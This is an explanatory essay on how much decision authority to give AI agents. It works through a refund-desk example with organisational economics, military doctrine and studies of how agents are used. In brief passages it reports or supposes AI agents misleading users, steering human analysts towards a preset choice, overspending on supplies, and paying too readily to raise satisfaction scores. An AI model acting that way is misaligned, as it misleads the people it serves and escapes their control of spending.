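# Delegating decisions to AI agents at the point of execution: the case for and against

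## What it means to let an AI agent decide

Delegating a decision to an AI agent means letting software choose an action and carry it out without first asking a person. Companies already do this with computer code, customer service and, on a smaller scale, money. The case for it draws on a common rule of organisational design that decisions belong where the action happens, because whoever is there knows most and can act soonest. The rule was developed for people, such as a shop assistant who may replace a faulty kettle without ringing head office. But a shop assistant has a job to lose, remembers last week's customers and may feel awkward about approving too many replacements. Software has none of this unless someone builds it in, so how much of the rule applies to AI agents is an open question.

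### Agents, authority and owners

Researchers have not settled what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Most accounts include a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal someone has set for it, and that is enough for the present question. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to read an order record or send a payment. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that tools define what an agent can do in the world. An agent with no tools for acting cannot send a payment itself, though it may still mislead its user.

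Decision authority is the right to choose an action and carry it out without asking anyone else. The point of execution is the place and moment the action happens, for example when a refund leaves the account or a server setting changes.

An AI agent's authority is distinct from its skill and its independence. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, add that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They note that an agent with only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with many more tools stops to ask its user for feedback. If they are right, a company that adopts a better model still has to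 choose how much to let the agent decide.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The owner is the named person who sets the agent's limits, can change or stop it, and answers for its results over time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, shows how owning an agent differs from delegating to it. Alice owns a trading agent and permits it to trade up to $50,000 during a set period. When the period ends, the permission lapses, but Alice still owns the agent.

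An agent can also delegate work to other agents, forming a chain. An agent that assigns work to others and checks the results is called an orchestrator. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires that no agent in the chain grant more authority than it has, so an orchestrator allowed to spend $100 could not authorize a helper to spend $500.

### The refund desk

An online shop, for example, might allow its AI customer-service agent to pay refunds. A customer writes that her boots arrived with a split sole and asks for her $60 back. The agent can read the order record, look at the photograph she sent, refund the money and email her. The shop is the principal, and the head of customer service is the agent's owner.

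Customers consider refunds among the easier decisions to delegate to AI. In Avaya's *What Your Customers Really Think About AI Agency*, a survey of 558 US adults by a company that sells customer-service software, 41% would authorise AI in advance to start an eligible refund, but only 8% would let it buy something within a spending limit they had set. Customers may also use agents of their own. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a San Francisco mother who got $250 back by having an agent handle her online returns. When the company and the customer each use an agent, the two agents handle the same payment for principals who want different things.

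The decision at the point of execution is only whether to pay this claim now. But the shop also has longer-horizon commitments, meaning obligations that outlast the task. It has a refund budget for the year and a published returns policy, and it wants this customer to trust it enough to come back. Nobody can see the state of the budget or the policy by looking at one pair of boots. Suppose the policy allows returns for 30 days, and the agent pays 200 late claims a month at $60 each because every customer has a plausible story. Each payment may have been defensible, but together they cost the shop $12,000 a month outside its own policy, and the 30-day limit no longer holds in practice, although nobody decided to drop it.

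How easily the shop can undo an action also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats reversibility as one of the main properties of a task that someone might delegate. It classes drafting an email as reversible and sending it to an outsider as irreversible. A refund falls in between, since the shop can ask for its money back but will probably lose the customer by asking.

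Now suppose the agent pays someone who never bought any boots. The shop assigned the agent the task, so the agent was responsible for it, meaning it had a duty to get the work done. Accountability means having to explain the decision and bear consequences for it, and the agent is poorly suited to this. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Duet observes that agents lack an employee's legal accountability and reputational incentives. So the owner has to be accountable, and if nobody with power over the agent answers for its decisions, there is an accountability gap.

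Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, can fall on yet another party. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank have warned customers that they may have to bear the losses if an AI agent with access to their accounts makes a mistake, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). These warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection law.

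### Steps of delegation

A shop does not have to choose between a passive program and a free agent. It can hand over the refund desk by degrees:

1. The agent recommends. It reads the claim and suggests paying, and a clerk decides and pays.
2. The agent acts after approval. It prepares the payment and sends an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow that one action. The money moves when a clerk clicks yes.
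3. The agent acts within limits and escalates the rest. It pays claims up to $100 by itself. Larger or stranger ones go up to someone with more authority, which is what escalation means.
4. The agent acts and reports. It pays every claim it finds valid, and staff read a summary afterwards.
5. The agent sets its own sub-goals. The shop asks it to keep customers happy at a reasonable cost, and the agent works out what that involves, perhaps searching for late parcels and offering refunds before anyone complains.

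Formally, an agent has no decision authority until it may pay without asking, but its advice can still influence the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. A clerk who pays on an agent's advice may likewise be making less of the decision than the job description suggests.

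*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces ladders of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer, who can only watch. The agent contacts the approver only in specified risky situations, so the approver corresponds roughly to the supervisor of an agent with a $100 limit.

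Agents that set sub-goals fit such a ladder less neatly. Trumpler and colleagues describe levels at which a human always owns the overall goal, while the agent takes over first execution, then forming tasks, then breaking the goal into parts, and finally interpreting the goal itself. These levels are separate from who approves each payment, so an agent could plan an entire refund campaign and still need a person to approve each $60 refund.

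Mona, an agent that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of a small café in Stockholm, had both kinds of freedom. It handled pricing, stock and hiring. According to Duet, it ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed.

### How far people have gone

The most detailed evidence on actual use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its Claude models. It also draws on usage of Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

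Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stayed close to 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth and did not jump with each new model, Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also gaining trust and attempting bigger jobs.

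Experience changes how people supervise agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers.

The study's explanation for this apparent contradiction is that newcomers who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other factors could produce the same numbers. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correcting. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may just reflect people changing a setting (automated review has since become the default, according to Anthropic's *Auto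 mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anyone who reaches 750 sessions also presumably liked the tool enough to keep using it. The figures are therefore good evidence of what committed users do, but much weaker evidence that they are right to do it.

In the API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The human-involvement figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

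A shop with a refund desk can learn less from this than it would like, because all the data come from one company and the richest part comes from programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. A refund has no such test, so a wrongly paid claim looks like any other until somebody checks the boots. Software work made up nearly half of the API calls, and customer service a few percent at most. The researchers saw those calls one at a time, so they could not tell whether a clerk reviewed the result later, or whether the action was real or part of a test.

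In a newer and broader study, Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools from many providers and used downloads as a proxy for use. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use. Software still accounted for 90% of downloads, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Downloads count installations, so they may reflect what developers were trying out more than what companies rely on. Stein also cites an earlier survey in which 68% of those deploying agents let them take only a few steps, typically ten at most, before a person intervened.

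Outside programming, how much an AI agent decides seems to depend as much on the product as on the job. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. A blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and one human prompt in Claude Code. Part of the gap remained between sessions running on the same model, which supports the claim by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design choice.

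Office work is now a large use of AI agents. *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*, an article in The Decoder, describes an analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, about half of which were for business operations and text work.

Anthropic is at the far end of the range. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Yet in the same month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development, with a human supervising, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. Anthropic makes agents, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that people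 can hand over a great deal of work without giving agents full autonomy.

### Four positions

How much of this an organisation ought to allow is where opinion divides, roughly into four camps. Put in terms of the refund desk, they are:

- The agent with the claim in front of it should decide, because it has the freshest facts and waiting for permission costs time.
- The centre should decide, because only the centre can see all the claims together and treat like cases alike.
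- The agent may handle routine claims, but a person should decide wherever a mistake would be large or hard to undo.
- The agent may pay the claim, while a named human owner keeps the budget, the policy and the customer relationship, and answers for how they turn out.

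## The case for deciding where the action happens

The best arguments for letting the agent at the refund desk decide were written about human decision-makers. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a government could plan a whole economy from the centre. Economists have since applied his argument to decisions inside firms, and armed forces reached a similar conclusion independently.

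### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought an economy runs just as much on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper knows that a certain ship has room this week, and that knowledge is worth money only to someone who can act on it before the ship sails.

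The shipper could report the empty space to a planning office. But an office that receives thousands of such reports has to turn them into statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. The planners might learn how much cargo space is empty across the country but not which ships have it. Hayek concluded that the planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

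He tied this closely to change. If everything went as expected, one good plan would leave little to decide. The more often circumstances shift, the more a firm loses by waiting for the centre to respond.

People who quote Hayek in favour of delegation often leave out his next point, that the man on the spot does not know enough either. He needs to fit his decision into what everyone else is doing, and in a market, prices help him do that. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up and its users use less, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A refund desk has no price to show how much of the year's budget is left, so the shop would have to supply the signal itself, perhaps by lowering the agent's limit as the budget runs down.

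In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) built on Hayek's point by distinguishing specific knowledge, which is costly to transfer, from general knowledge, which is cheap to transfer. To bring knowledge and decisions together, a firm can either transfer the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or give that right to whoever has the knowledge.

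Transferring knowledge takes longer than sending a message, because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it. It is also hard to know beforehand which fact will matter. Suppose a clerk knows that one courier leaves parcels out in the rain. She can pass this on in ten seconds once somebody asks why a customer's boots arrived soaked. To pass it on in advance, she would have to write down everything she knows about couriers, most of which nobody will ever use.

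Moving a decision may hand it to someone whose aims differ from the firm's. Jensen and Meckling picture a line from the chief executive's office to the lowest level of the firm. As a decision moves down the line, the firm loses less to poor information and more to conflicting aims. The best place for the decision is where moving it one more step down would increase the second loss by as much as it reduces the first.

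Suppose that when head office decides refunds, the shop loses $10,000 a month to mistakes from poor information and nothing to conflicting aims. If the head of customer service decides, it loses $5,000 to poor information and $1,000 to conflicting aims. If each clerk decides, it loses $2,000 to poor information and $5,000 to conflicting aims. The totals are $10,000, $6,000 and $7,000, so the head of customer service should decide, even though the clerks know more about the boots.

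Jensen and Meckling stress that specific knowledge exists at every level of a firm, so the argument doesn't place every decision at the bottom. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, while the finance chief knows how much the firm can afford to borrow. Better technology can also move decisions up or down. Computers let the head office of Mrs. Fields' Cookies direct its shops almost hour by hour, whereas satellite television let J.C. Penney's central buyers show goods to store managers, who then chose their own stock. AI could likewise carry knowledge up to the centre as well as down to the front line.

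Firms limit the harm from conflicting aims by measuring what people do and rewarding or punishing them for it. An AI agent's aims can also differ from the shop's. If the shop judges it by customer satisfaction scores, for example, it may pay too readily. Because the agent has no bonus to lose, the shop has to rely on testing, limits and the power to switch it off.

### Who really decides

A firm may delegate more than it realises. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager with too many proposals to investigate knows that if she overrides one blindly she may pick something worse. She therefore approves what her subordinate proposes, which gives him real authority even though she keeps the formal authority.

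A clerk who clicks yes on several hundred refund prompts a day is in much the same position. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, extends the idea to AI that gives advice in *Behavioural feasible set*. When a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. Park adds that the company selling the AI has already limited which recommendations the system will readily make, so the shop may be passing some of that authority to a supplier. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply to their critics that requiring a person's approval does not ensure that the person makes the decision.

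Aghion and Tirole's model also gives a reason to hand over formal authority deliberately. A principal and an employee each look for a good project. The principal finds out which projects are good with probability E, and the employee with probability e. The best project is worth B to the principal. The employee's favourite is worth only αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their aims agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is:

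- EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if she delegates it

If E and e were the same in both cases, keeping the right to decide would always be at least as good as delegating it. The difference is Ee(1 − α)B, the value of being able to overrule the employee when both know the facts. But delegation raises e, because an employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for the facts.

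Suppose B is $100 and E is 50%. The employee succeeds 50% of the time under supervision and 75% of the time when free to decide. If α is 0.9, the principal gets $72.50 by keeping authority and $80 by delegating, so she should delegate. If α is 0.6, she gets $65 by keeping authority and $57.50 by delegating, so she should keep it.

This argument is much weaker when the subordinate is software, because software does not get discouraged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* and point out that an AI has no significant effort cost once it is built. Without the gain in initiative, the formulas favour keeping the right to overrule, provided that using it takes no time or attention. In practice, using it takes the principal's attention and delays the action. The case for delegating to an AI agent therefore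 rests mostly on saving attention and time, whereas the case for delegating to people also rests on motivation.

Motivation still matters for the people who work alongside the AI. In the model by Athey and colleagues, a principal has both a human and an AI and gives one of them the final say. When the AI has the final say, the human makes less effort, and even less as the AI gets better. The researchers call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

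The effect can be large. In the simplest version of the model, a person working alone always finds an option worth 90% of the best one. If an AI that finds the best option half the time has the final say, the person stops looking half the time, and the principal's payoff falls from 90% of the maximum to about 73%. The principal does better with the AI only if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time, in which case the AI should decide.

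Athey and colleagues describe cases in which a firm would benefit from installing a less reliable AI than it could, because its staff would then stay alert. This is a theoretical result, and the numbers depend on how strongly people respond to incentives. The model also assumes that once an AI has learned the options, it picks the one the principal prefers. If that holds, the model supports letting a very reliable agent decide, without counting on inattentive staff to catch what it misses.

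### Asking for a report instead

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal often does better by letting the person on the spot decide than by having that person report the facts and deciding centrally. This holds when the conflict between their aims is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. As Foerster and Habermacher summarise the result, delegating avoids losing information in communication.

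Suppose the right compensation for a botched order could be anything from $0 to $60, only the clerk can tell what it is, and she always wants to pay $5 more than the shop would. If the shop lets her decide, every payment is $5 too high.

If the shop asks her for a figure instead, she will inflate it. The shop will expect this and discount it, so it can't rely on a precise figure from her. The most she can credibly report is whether the case is small, meaning under $20, or large. The shop then pays the middle of each range, $10 or $40. When the right amount is exactly $20, she would like to pay $25, which is halfway between the two payments, so she has nothing to gain by misreporting. But the payments now miss the right amount by about $8 on average, more than the $5 from delegating.

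Now suppose the clerk wants to overpay by $20. The shop can no longer believe anything she reports, so it might as well pay $30 every time and miss by $15 on average. That is better than letting her decide and missing by $20.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme, possibly because people who face a veto propose whatever will be approved. An approval prompt is a veto, so this finding suggests that adding one can do harm.

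Applying this to a refund agent calls for caution, for two reasons. First, many refunds are yes-or-no decisions, and in some models of such decisions, asking for advice works as well as delegating. Second, the clerk's report loses information because she slants it to get the decision she wants, but a shop that can see the photograph and order record the agent used can check most of what the agent reports. The main drawback of the agent's report is then the time it takes to read.

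### Intent from above, decisions from below

Military doctrine has a detailed working version of this view, called mission command. A commander decides what the force should achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. According to the US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), the approach goes back to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who saw that war had become too confusing for anyone to run in detail from the rear. A paper from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argues for the approach because operations move quickly and the people closest to a problem often understand best how to solve it.

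Subordinates have to act within the commander's stated intent, which is why the Australian Army Research Centre insists that mission command is not pure decentralisation. Under the US Air Force doctrine, they also may not accept more risk than the commander allows. The commander remains accountable for whether the mission succeeds, but the doctrine warns that commanders who have to answer for things they could not reasonably control will protect themselves by taking decisions back.

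The doctrine illustrates the danger of waiting with an episode from Bosnia. On 12 March 1994, French troops serving with the United Nations came under artillery fire near the town of Bihac. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but they needed permission from the UN envoy, who spent several hours deciding while he sought a political solution with the Bosnian Serb leader. Approval came around midnight. By then the weather was bad and the crews had trouble finding their targets again, and the mission was called off. Many French soldiers were injured during the wait.

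This is a strong example of the harm delay can do, but the Air Force chose it to support its argument. The envoy was weighing the political consequences of an air strike, which nobody could see from a cockpit. Whether the delay was a mistake depends partly on how the strike would have affected the negotiations.

For the refund desk, a statement of intent might be to put things right for customers who received faulty goods, keep to the returns policy, and spend no more than $20,000 a month. The agent would choose how to handle each claim. The trust behind the arrangement is harder to copy. The doctrine's model commander, General George Kenney, ran air forces in the south-west Pacific in the Second World War. He picked combat commanders he trusted and left the detailed planning to them. A shop that installed its agent last month has no comparable record on which to base that trust.

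Armed forces also find the principle easier to write down than to follow. The foreword to the Air Force document acknowledges that operations have been centralised at all levels in recent decades, even while official doctrine favoured decentralisation.

### Firms in a downturn

Better evidence that local decisions can benefit firms comes from the 2008 financial crisis. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) tests two opposing ideas. A crisis might favour centralised firms, because someone has to make painful decisions that local managers would resist, or it might favour decentralised firms, because local knowledge becomes more valuable when conditions change fast.

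The researchers had measured decentralisation before the crisis began. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers in medium-sized manufacturing firms how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The interviewers did not know how well each firm was doing, and the managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers. The interviews gave usable data on 1,330 firms in ten countries. A separate US Census survey covered about 8,800 plants.

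Aghion and colleagues then compared firms according to how badly the crisis had hit exports in their industry and country. Where exports fell, sales at decentralised firms shrank by 8.2% a year, against 11.8% at centralised ones. The gap among American plants was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points. Where exports held up, there was practically no difference.

Firms were not randomly assigned to be centralised or decentralised, so a hidden difference between them could explain part of the gap. Several checks make that less likely. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the crisis, and the result held when the researchers compared plants within the same firm. The advantage was also greatest where firms were dropping and adding products fastest, as one would expect from Hayek's argument. It faded after about five years, and the researchers say that decentralisation will be the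 wrong choice in many environments.

The study looked at experienced plant managers, with careers at stake, who were deciding on matters such as investment and hiring. It supports letting them decide locally in turbulent times, but it has no direct bearing on whether software should approve a refund in two seconds. At most, it is a reason to delegate more refund decisions when conditions are changing quickly, such as in the week after a bad batch of boots goes out.

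### When delegating a refund pays

If delegating to an AI agent mainly saves time and attention, the shop can weigh those savings against the cost of extra mistakes. Let D be the cost of having a person review a claim, including the clerk's time and the customer's annoyance at waiting. The agent makes a mistake with probability p, a human reviewer lets a mistake through with probability r, and a mistake costs L.

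Without review, the average cost per claim is p × L. With review, it is r × L + D. Delegating is therefore cheaper when:

(p − r) × L < D

Suppose review costs $2 and reduces the share of claims decided wrongly from 3% to 1%. Since review corrects 2% of claims, it breaks even when a wrong decision loses $2 divided by 0.02, or $100. For the $60 boots, review would prevent an average loss of $1.20, less than it costs, so the agent should decide. For a $400 coat, it would prevent an average loss of $8, so a person should review the claim. A fixed limit of $100, like the one on the ladder of delegation described earlier, is the simplest form of this rule.

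The limit is sensitive to the error rates, as these examples with D held at $2 show:

| Agent's error rate (p) | Error rate after review (r) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $50 |
| 3% | 1% | $100 |
| 2% | 1% | $200 |
| 3% | 2.5% | $400 |
| 3% | 3% | None: review never pays |

In the last two rows, the agent is no better than before, but the reviewer is worse, perhaps because of the rubber-stamping that Aghion and Tirole describe. A shop with inattentive reviewers would save money by letting the agent decide larger claims, although it might do better to fix the reviewing. Urgency also raises the limit. If a customer needs the money today to buy boots for a trip tomorrow, waiting might raise D to $10, and the break-even loss would be $500.

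The rule treats each claim as a separate gamble, but an AI agent's mistakes may be linked. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 claims a month at $60 each. If a scattered 3% go wrong, it loses $18,000 every month, which it can plan for. Now suppose there is instead a 3% chance each month that the agent misreads the policy and wrongly pays every claim. The average loss is still $18,000 a month, but it comes as an occasional loss of $600,000. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, though the second could put the shop out of business. A team of clerks can share a misunderstanding too, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

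Later costs are also easy to leave out. If customers hear that the shop pays late claims, and each wrongly paid $60 claim brings in another like it, the first one costs at least $120. That is above the $100 limit, so a person should have looked at it. The shop notices D at once, in wages and impatient emails, but the later part of L may not show up until the end of the year. An error in the estimate is therefore likely to favour delegation.

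Some losses fall on someone other than the shop. If the agent wrongly refuses a valid claim, the customer loses $60 and the shop keeps it. If the shop counts only its own losses, L may be close to zero or even negative, and the rule then favours letting the agent refuse claims without review. A fair rule would include the customer's loss in L, but the shop has little reason to do so unless customers complain or the law makes it pay.

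### How widely people hold this view

Several consultancies now apply the principle to AI agents. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* describes a scenario in which one manager with a small human team directs hundreds of agents that act autonomously around the clock. Yet it also calls for explicit human accountability for every such workflow and reserves full independence for the highest of three levels. Its example of that level is a system that recommends groceries to online shoppers, a much less consequential decision to delegate than paying out money.

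Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, compares designing an agent's working environment to managing a team. It recommends "bounded autonomy", in which a company specifies what an agent may decide, under which conditions, and who is accountable. It also warns that these limits may not cover everything the company cares about. For example, a purchasing agent might stay within its budget but accept contract terms that hurt the company for years.

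Academic supporters also attach conditions. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu treats delegation to AI much as economists treat delegation to people, as a trade of control for expertise. Mateescu considers it legitimate only if users have authorised it, its scope is limited, and users can understand and contest what the agent does. In Mateescu's view, users must also keep enough practical skill to supervise the agent.

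These few publications cannot show that most organisations favour deciding at the point of execution, and consultancies sell help with projects of this kind. Opinion has been mixed even about delegating decisions to human staff. Aghion and colleagues quote two Economist Intelligence Unit articles published six months apart in 2009. The first advised firms to decentralise during the recession, and the second to centralise.

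Companies are more cautious with AI agents than consultants recommend, and their practice is the better guide. In the survey that Stein cites, most of those deploying agents limited them to a few steps at a time. The main exception is programming, where experienced users often switch off approval prompts and delegation within limits is arguably common practice. The evidence does not show that it is the norm for refunds, or for most other work that involves customers or money.

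## The case for deciding at the centre

The case for local decisions rests largely on knowledge that is hard to pass on, and AI may be making it easy. If software at head office can read every order record, photograph and chat log as it arrives, head office can know what a clerk knows, such as that one courier leaves parcels in the rain. It can also see all the claims together, which no clerk can. Suppose four customers at each of five branches return boots with split soles. Each branch puts its few returns down to bad luck, but head office sees all 20, stops selling the boots and bills the supplier.

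Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this idea formally in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI weakens two obstacles to central control: local knowledge that nobody could write down, and the limited amount of information any one decision-maker can process.

### A headquarters and two cafés

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. It compares headquarters owning both cafés with each manager owning her own. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

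Before the cafés earn anything, each party chooses how much to invest in things a contract cannot specify, such as the time a manager spends learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. The three then divide the earnings by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. A manager who could earn good money without headquarters gets a larger share under this rule, so she has more reason to invest.

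Two numbers then decide the comparison:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it directs hers alone. It is at least 1.
- α, the local autonomy share, is the fraction of that single-café yield that the manager could get without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra day spent learning local tastes yields $60 when a manager and headquarters run her café together. The Shapley value gives a weight of one sixth to what she adds in partnership with headquarters and one half to what she could earn alone. (It also counts what she adds when all three work together, but that is the same under both forms of ownership.) If headquarters owns both cafés, the day brings her $10 × λ. If she owns her café, it brings her $10 from the partnership and $30 × α from being able to go it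 alone. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when 10λ is more than 10 + 30α, or:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So whenever the inequality holds, everyone invests more under central ownership and total surplus is higher.

λ has to exceed 1.6 if α is 0.2, and 2.5 if α is 0.5. Suppose λ is 2. The extra day then brings the manager $20 under central ownership. If she owned the café, it would bring her $16 with α at 0.2 and $25 with α at 0.5, so the condition holds only when α is 0.2.

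The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that local ownership is better. Even with α at 0.5, central ownership could produce more in total if headquarters' own investments, such as a better supply network, mattered enough to make up for the manager's weaker incentive.

### Knowledge that cannot move, and knowledge that can

In the model so far, headquarters can run a café without its manager. Hayek objected that it usually can't, because the manager knows things that headquarters doesn't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig account for this by giving each manager a piece of knowledge without which her café is worth nothing.

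If she cannot transfer that knowledge, the result reverses. When headquarters works with only one manager, it cannot make use of the other café, even if it owns the building and the ovens. Owning both cafés therefore adds nothing to the partnership, and λ drops out of the calculation. The extra day brings the manager $10 under central ownership, compared with $10 + $30 × α if she owns the café. Headquarters' incentive is the same either way, so local ownership is better for any α above zero, however much the two cafés might have gained from coordination.

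AI that records the knowledge reverses the result again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI does this: it makes old documents searchable, extracts know-how from recordings and transcripts of skilled people at work, and finds patterns that no person knew, for example in fraud. Once the knowledge can go wherever the café goes, headquarters can own both, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies as before. Walmart's head office can now learn from its sales data which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive.

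The second obstacle is capacity. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them. If the managers are all alike, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can follow them all. Most businesses could plausibly gain a fifth from coordination, but a twelvefold gain is hard to imagine. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K greatly because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and search far more.

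The model is about who owns things and how hard people work to improve them. It leaves out delay and accountability, so it has no bearing on what speed is worth or who should answer for a bad decision. It also has to be applied with care when the local decision-maker is software. The manager invests partly because she could leave and run the café herself. A refund agent has no such prospect, and it will read an order record just as closely whoever owns the shop. Its α is effectively zero, so any gain from coordination favours the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do see one reason to give AI agents some authority of their own, which is that nobody can specify in advance everything an agent might run into.

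### Signs of centralisation

Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields' Cookies used a system to direct when its stores mixed dough, called in extra staff and even handed out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to choose what each store would stock and how much of it.

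Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The market share of the four biggest American retailers has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and other researchers have found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

The two company histories are direct evidence, but two companies are a small sample, and technology moved decisions the other way at J.C. Penney. The market shares are weaker evidence because concentration among firms does not show where decisions are made inside them. A chain can double in size while giving its managers more freedom. Most of these changes also came before today's AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves caution that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful systems.

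### Forces in the other direction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better at some tasks that depend on being present, such as reading a face, and at rare cases with little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to steer itself and trading firms place their software next to the exchange. Privacy law may stop a company from pooling its data, and people may want a human judge or pilot. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods, which fits the evidence from the 2008 crisis. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

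The arguments for deciding locally hardly apply to refunds at an online shop. The claim arrives as text and a photograph, which head office can open as easily as anyone else, and a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter. Local knowledge adds little when the "point of execution" is just another screen. It matters more at a shop counter, where a clerk can pick up the returned boot and bend it.

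In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well push decisions outwards. Head office already holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down. In a franchise, it understands marketing and supply chains, while the branch often works from a manual. If AI makes that knowledge portable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that platforms such as Shopify give millions of small sellers shared tools while letting them make their own business decisions.

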